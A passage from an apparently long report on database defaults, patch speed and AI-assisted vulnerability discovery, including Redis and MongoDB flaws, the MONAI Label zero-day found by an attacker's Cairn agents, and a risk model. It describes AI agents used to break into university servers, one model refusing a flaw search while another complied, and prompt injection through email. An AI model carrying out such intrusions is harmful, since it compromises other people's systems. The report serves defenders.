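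Even 139 may be too high, because many of those cases were websites whose owner had not yet finished the installation. The first visitor to choose an administrator password completes the installation, and the researchers could not tell whether that visitor was the owner or an attacker.

Old defaults can stay online long after a project has changed them. In December 2015, 20 months after the release of version 2.6, at least a fifth of the open MongoDB servers that Shodan found ran versions from the 2.4 series, which still listened on every address by default. Most of the open servers were on rented cloud machines. Shodan suggested that hosting companies did not update their ready-made system images often enough, which would mean that even a new machine could start with an old default. Rapid7 complained in 2017 that most hosting companies did not offer secure-by-default images for these databases.

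People also copy settings from each other. Morag searched Docker Hub, a public library of container images, for images containing one particular command that starts MongoDB on 0.0.0.0 without authentication. Over three months, the search found 763 images from 30 accounts. Most had a few hundred downloads, but two projects had more than 15,000 each. Anyone who uses one of these images gets MongoDB with the loopback default already overridden, whether the version is old or recent.

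Such an image becomes dangerous if the owner publishes the port or lets the container use the host's network directly, though Morag acknowledges that it is not dangerous by itself. MongoDB's own container image also listens on every address by default, as does most server software in containers. When Morag's team put open MongoDB containers on the internet as decoys, all of them had ransom notes within days.

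A container image can require a password more easily than it can restrict the listening address, because restricting the address can stop neighbouring containers from connecting. The official image for PostgreSQL, another database, will not create a new database until the owner sets a password or explicitly opts out. The official MongoDB and Redis images accept a password but start without one by default. *NoSQL Breakdown*, a 2020 academic study of MongoDB, Redis and similar databases, reports in its abstract that these products offer access control but allow access without it by default.

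### Two database flaws found in 2025

Two serious flaws in 2025 tested these defaults in different ways. The first, CVE-2025-49844, was in the part of Redis that runs small programs sent by callers and written in the language Lua. Redis runs these programs in a restricted environment, but Wiz found that a specially written one could escape it and run any command on the server. The flaw had been in the code for about 13 years.

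In his 2015 post, antirez wrote that people kept sending him reports about escapes from the Lua environment, which he found odd because Redis was already insecure if strangers could reach it. The 2025 flaw shows why such reports matter on a server with a password. An attacker had to log in before sending a program, so a good password kept strangers from using the flaw, but anyone could use it on the roughly 60,000 servers without authentication. If the container image had required a password, most of those servers would probably have been much safer on the day the flaw became public.

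Requiring a password did not protect MongoDB servers against CVE-2025-14847, which researchers named MongoBleed, because the server decompressed messages before checking who had sent them. It also did not verify the size stated in a compressed message, so a caller could send a false size and get back fragments of the server's memory, which might include passwords or customers' data.

Censys counted about 87,000 potentially vulnerable MongoDB servers on the internet in December 2025, roughly 28 times the number Morag found without access control the following month. The loopback default would have protected them all from strangers, but their owners had opened them to the network, often because other machines needed the database. These servers needed the patch or a firewall that admitted only those machines.

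Morag mentions MongoBleed but still describes the 3,100 open servers as the only truly problematic ones. About 95,000 of the servers in the search had at least one known vulnerability, but Morag plays these vulnerabilities down because most could only crash the database or do similarly limited harm. That view is reasonable for the ransom attacks, which needed no coding error, but it underrates MongoBleed, which let strangers read passwords from the memory of password-protected servers.

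## How fast flaws are exploited and fixed, and what patches and defaults each achieve

A patch protects an installation only if the owner applies it before an attacker exploits the flaw. AI has sped up attackers and greatly increased the number of flaws that maintainers have to fix.

### Advisory numbers in 2026

GitHub keeps a public database of security advisories. Its staff review some of them, checking the details and matching each one to the affected packages and versions. GitHub uses the reviewed advisories to send developers automatic warnings, called Dependabot alerts.

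In *Agents on the Patch Path*, Segal, Segal and colleagues (2026) collected all 35,774 reviewed advisories on 23 September 2026. Of these, 10,492 dated from 2026, compared with 3,376 to 3,693 in each of the three previous years. Adjusted for the unfinished year, the 2026 rate was about four times the earlier rate. OpenClaw had 629 of the 2026 advisories, more than any other project but only 6% of the year's total, so the growth extends well beyond agent software.

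GitHub's reviewers fell behind on the advisories that projects publish on their own GitHub pages. The median wait for review was 0.4 days for advisories that reached the reviewed database in January, 5.7 days for those in May and 41.4 days for those in September. A developer who relies on the automatic warnings could therefore learn of a flaw about six weeks after the project announced it.

Attackers exploit only about 1.4% of recorded flaws, according to the security company VulnCheck, and that share has stayed roughly the same. Clubic reported in November 2026 that public records listed more than 100,000 new flaws for the year, over twice the total for 2025. If the share has held steady, the number of exploited flaws has also about doubled.

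An owner can't treat every advisory as an emergency, and the 1.4% figure is a good reason not to, but it is an average over all kinds of software. A flaw that lets a stranger run commands on a server that holds many API keys is much more attractive to attackers than most, and several such flaws in Langflow, LiteLLM and Ray were added to CISA's KEV catalogue.

### From a public fix to an attack

Usually, a researcher reports a flaw privately, and everyone involved agrees to keep it secret, under an embargo, while the maintainers prepare a fix. The maintainers then publish the fix and an advisory together. This approach assumes that attackers can do little without the details of the flaw.

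Madhavapeddy (2026), in *Just a rumour of a bug is enough*, argues that the assumption no longer holds. Madhavapeddy, a computer scientist at Cambridge who helps maintain the programming language OCaml, was fixing a path traversal flaw in cohttp, an OCaml library for web servers. This kind of flaw lets a caller use a file path that leads outside the permitted folder. Someone had found the cohttp flaw with Anthropic's model Claude Fable and reported it privately.

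Before studying the fix in detail, Madhavapeddy asked an AI agent to look for problems in how the code handled paths. Claude refused, but the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro found several related flaws. His agent also built a working attack on a test server in under a minute. He then posted the proposed fix publicly for comment, and within about ten minutes his own website was receiving attack requests of this kind.

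The ten-minute figure comes from one website, and automated scanners try path traversal on websites all the time, so some of those requests may have been unrelated to the fix. His own experiment is better evidence. It suggests that an attacker who knows roughly where to look no longer needs to see the fix, and a question on a mailing list could reveal where to look.

In an older test, an agent using GPT-4 exploited 87% of 15 known flaws when given their descriptions, but only one (7%) without them. The sample is tiny and the model is long out of date. Newer agents depend less on such descriptions.

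Another of his figures, from Google's threat researchers, is a mean time to exploit of minus seven days, which means attackers used a flaw on average a week before its patch came out. In 2018–19, they took about 63 days after the patch. The average covers only flaws that attackers exploited, and a few used secretly for months can pull it below zero, so it doesn't mean that a typical flaw is under attack before its patch appears. When the patch comes first, owners may have only hours to install it. The first attempt against marimo, a notebook program, came nine hours after its advisory, and the first against Langflow's public-flow flaw came after 20 hours.

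Some maintainers have begun to question embargoes. Jeremy Stanley coordinates security reports for several large open-source projects. In April 2026, he wrote on a mailing list hosted by Openwall (2026) that he was "sorely tempted" to assume that anyone could find a flaw that a researcher had found with AI, and to stop keeping such flaws secret. In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, Stanley (2026) added that his projects' procedures were "bursting at the seams" because of the volume of reports.

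Publishing a flaw before a patch exists lets owners protect themselves, for example by closing a port, but it also alerts less capable attackers. Early publication does less harm if strangers already cannot reach most installations.

### MONAI Label: eleven weeks without a patch

MONAI Label is an open-source tool that uses AI to help label medical images. Like much agent software, it ships with authentication off, though it isn't agent software itself. In September 2026 an attacker's AI agents found a previously unreported flaw in it.

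The agents ran on Cairn, an open-source framework that coordinates AI agents to break into computer systems. Companies normally use it to test their own defences. The attacker had left the Cairn server open to the internet without a login, and Amazon's security researchers found it on 10 September and could read its whole history. The attacker had given the agents the addresses of university servers in East Asia and one instruction, to "obtain shell access", meaning the ability to run commands.

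Most of the AI agents' attempts failed. Constantin (2026) reports in *Hackers’ AI agents found a zero-day in 11 minutes, Amazon says* that the agents spent about 16 hours and 148 steps on one university's Redis database without success. On another server, they tried more than 30,000 username and password combinations, and none worked.

A third server ran MONAI Label. The agents mapped its functions, found an upload feature and discovered through testing that the name of an uploaded file could direct it to a different folder. About 11 minutes after they began mapping the application, they were writing files to any folder they chose. Reed (2026), in *SecBlog Weekly 013*, points out that full control took longer. In a later session, the agents placed a program in a file that Python loads whenever it starts, then used MONAI Label's training function to start Python.

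Greig (2026) reports in *Amazon says Chinese hackers used Cairn AI tool to discover apparent zero-day* that the attacker then used the flaw against a second university. Amazon is highly confident that the flaw was new, because its researchers found no earlier fix, advisory or mention of it. Amazon did not name the application, but Reed identified it from an advisory that credits Amazon.

MONAI Label's maintainers published that advisory on 18 November and released a fixed version, 0.8.6, on 22 November. CISA added the flaw to the KEV catalogue the next day and gave US federal agencies until 26 November to act. The attacker's campaign had begun on 8 September, 75 days before the fix. During that time, installing every update immediately gave owners no protection against the flaw.

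A login on MONAI Label might have stopped the agents, since their password guessing failed wherever they tried it, but only if the login covered the upload feature. The maintainers now advise owners to update, turn on authentication, and keep the tool off untrusted networks.

Earlier in the year, attackers had used AI to develop an exploit for a previously unknown flaw. The Next Web's *Google found the first AI-generated zero-day exploit* reports that a criminal group planned to use such an exploit on a large scale, but Google stopped it.

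### Finding and fixing flaws with AI

Defenders have the same tools. Segal and colleagues searched the histories of 7,643 projects for signs of AI coding agents, such as a note crediting an agent as co-author of a change. They then looked for security advisories that cited those changes. They excluded 29 advisories because "Devin" referred to a person rather than the AI agent of that name. That left 469 advisories, 448 of which cited a change that explicitly credited an agent.

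The share of all reviewed advisories with such signs rose from 1.0% in 2025 to 4.1% in 2026, and was between 6.4% and 9.9% in each month from July to September. The true share is probably higher, because many developers don't credit the agents they use. A credit also doesn't show how much of the fix an agent wrote, and the researchers did not test whether the fixes worked.

Finding a flaw now often takes much less time than fixing it. Willison (2026) quotes a timeline from Wiz, which used AI models to find a flaw in PHP, a programming language behind many websites. Wiz found the flaw on 19 August 2026 and took two days to confirm that a stranger could use it to run code on the website systems Drupal and WordPress. Wiz reported the flaw on 24 August. PHP's security team acknowledged the report on 21 September, and patched versions came out on 21 October, 58 days after the report.

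Small projects face the same pressure. In August, Willison (2026) relayed an account from Nick Craig-Wood, who maintains the file-copying program rclone. The project had received about 20 security reports through GitHub in its first ten years and then more than 40 in a month. About three-quarters contained something that needed attention.

Whether AI can close this gap depends partly on how well it repairs flaws. In *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?*, Heldt, Turk and colleagues (2026) asked each of three AI systems to attack and repair the same 209 publicly known memory-safety flaws. An attack succeeded if it reproduced the fault, and a repair succeeded if the program still built and the fault disappeared.

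| Model | Successful attacks (of 209) | Successful repairs (of 209) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 201 | 178 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 167 | 120 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 161 | 175 |

Two of the three were better at attacking. The third was slightly better at repairing, but the difference could be due to chance. The researchers also tested a wider set of models in five software environments whose flaws were not public. Repair scores were higher than attack scores in two environments and lower in the other three. Attack and repair have different pass marks, so these scores do not measure which side is stronger overall.

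A patch that stops one attack may not stop others. Heldt and colleagues tried other attacks on software where the original one no longer worked, and at least one succeeded in 92 of 524 tests (18%). Some of those tests used software that was only partly patched, so the rate for finished patches may be lower.

*PATCHBENCH* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that AI agents passed fewer repair tasks when their patches were checked more strictly. The benchmark has 213 tasks in C and C++. The best three of 11 agents passed more than 97% of tasks when the only check was whether the known attack still worked, and 75% to 82% when the check used several variants of the attack. When the program also had to keep behaving correctly on ordinary input, they solved about half, and 67 tasks were not solved by any of the 11 agents.

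In one example from an earlier benchmark, an agent added a check where a program crashed, although the mistake was elsewhere in the code. The check covered only one of several routines with the same weakness. OpenClaw's maintainers left a similar gap when they fixed the sender-name flaw in only one chat adapter. Agents can write patches quickly, but someone still has to check whether the patch removes the cause.

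### How quickly owners update

Even a perfect patch has to reach the machines that need it, and there seem to be few measurements of how long this takes for self-hosted agents. Download figures, such as those for Ray, show which versions people and build systems fetch, not which ones are running. Most counts of exposed agents record neither the version nor how it changes over time.

The nearest evidence on how quickly owners update comes from older tools. In the scan by Karl and colleagues, only about 2% of the open servers changed version in four weeks. The owners of these servers had not set up a login, so they were probably less attentive than most, and some may have had no update to install. Morag's search ten years after the first MongoDB warnings found a known vulnerability in nearly half of the visible servers. Both results suggest that many owners take months to update, if they update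 at all, but neither gives a rate that can be applied to OpenClaw or Langflow.

### A simple model

The number of installations that a stranger could attack through a particular flaw is roughly:

**installations at risk = N × r × u**

N is the number of installations, r is the share that an attacker can reach without a valid credential, and u is the share still unpatched. A secure default lowers r before anyone knows about the flaw, and a patch lowers u afterwards.

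The figures in this example are invented. Suppose 100,000 people have installed an agent. With the old default, a stranger can reach 10% of the installations without a credential. A secure default from the start would have cut that share to 2%. The patch comes out on day 0.

| Day | Still unpatched (u) | At risk with the old default (r = 10%) | At risk with the secure default (r = 2%) |
|---|---|---|---|
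| 0 | 100% | 10,000 | 2,000 |
| 7 | 70% | 7,000 | 1,400 |
| 30 | 40% | 4,000 | 800 |
| 90 | 20% | 2,000 | 400 |

If attackers search the whole internet on the first day, they find 10,000 vulnerable machines with the old default and 2,000 with the secure one. Patching alone takes 90 days to reduce the number to 2,000. Patching alone leaves fewer vulnerable machines than the secure default alone once u falls below the new r divided by the old r, in this case 2% ÷ 10%, or 20%.

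The default therefore achieves more when attacks start early. In the MONAI Label case, u was 100% for at least 75 days, so r alone determined how many servers the attacker could use. The default also continues to help with each new flaw. If researchers disclose six such flaws in a year, u returns to 100% six times, and with the old default the number at risk returns to 10,000 each time.

Patching achieves more than changing the default when attackers are slow or when the new default barely changes r. New defaults mostly affect new installations. Suppose 60% of the owners in the example installed the agent before the change and kept the old setting. Then r falls only to 6.8% (60% of 10% plus 40% of 2%), and patching overtakes the default soon after the first week. For a public chatbot or an MCP server meant to serve strangers, a new default may hardly lower r.

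Multiplying r by u assumes that owners of reachable installations patch as quickly as everyone else, but they may well be slower. If 70% of reachable installations were still unpatched on day 30, instead of the 40% in the table, the old default would leave 7,000 at risk rather than 4,000.

### What the model leaves out

The model covers only attackers who connect to the software without a credential. It leaves out instructions hidden in an email, which the agent fetches itself, and malicious web pages, which can reach a loopback address through the owner's browser.

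An attacker with a stolen credential isn't part of r either. The attacker who used LiteLLM's leaked master key looked like a legitimate administrator, so neither a required login nor an up-to-date version would have kept them out.

If the flaw is in the login itself, or in code that runs before it, r has to include every installation that a stranger can reach, with or without a password. Suppose that 30% of the installations in the example can be reached from the internet and two-thirds of those have a password. A flaw in the password check then puts all 30,000 at risk on day 0, rather than only the 10,000 without a password. Requiring a password would not reduce that number, but listening only on loopback would. MongoBleed was in code that ran before the login, so it threatened password-protected MongoDB servers as well as open ones.

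The model also counts every installation equally, although one may hold a company's model keys and another only test data. It treats every update as safe, so it is a poor guide to poisoned releases.

### Automatic updates

Automatic updating is itself a default. The software installs new versions unless the owner turns updates off, so u falls without anyone having to read an advisory. Madhavapeddy gives the example of Google, which sends fixes for its Chrome browser directly to users. Maintainers of open-source software such as Docker and OCaml can't easily do the same, because they don't control the machines their code runs on.

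In the example, if 80% of installations updated themselves within a day, u would fall to 20% on day 1 instead of day 90. With the old default, 2,000 installations would then be at risk, the same number as with the secure default on day 0. Automatic updates would not have helped against the MONAI Label attacks, though, because there was no patch to install.

The same speed helps anyone who publishes a malicious version. LiteLLM's October release was available as a Python package for a little over 100 minutes. If 80,000 installations each check for updates once a day, at random times, about 5,600 will check within 100 minutes and install the malware. Listening only on loopback doesn't protect them, since the software downloads the update itself. Those machines would already be compromised, whereas the 10,000 at risk in the table would only be open to attack.

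Waiting a day before installing each update would have avoided both of LiteLLM's malicious releases. It would also have been quick enough to fix LiteLLM's database flaw, which attackers first used about 36 hours after it was listed. But a delay works only if someone notices the malicious version during the wait, and it leaves every reachable installation vulnerable for another day. In the example, that is 10,000 installations with the old default and 2,000 with the secure one, so a project with secure defaults can more safely wait longer.

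Automatic updates can also bring new defaults to old installations, which otherwise change slowly. Changes to login settings need care, however. Langflow's new login requirement could lock out owners who had never seen their password, and an overnight update would give them no chance to set one first.
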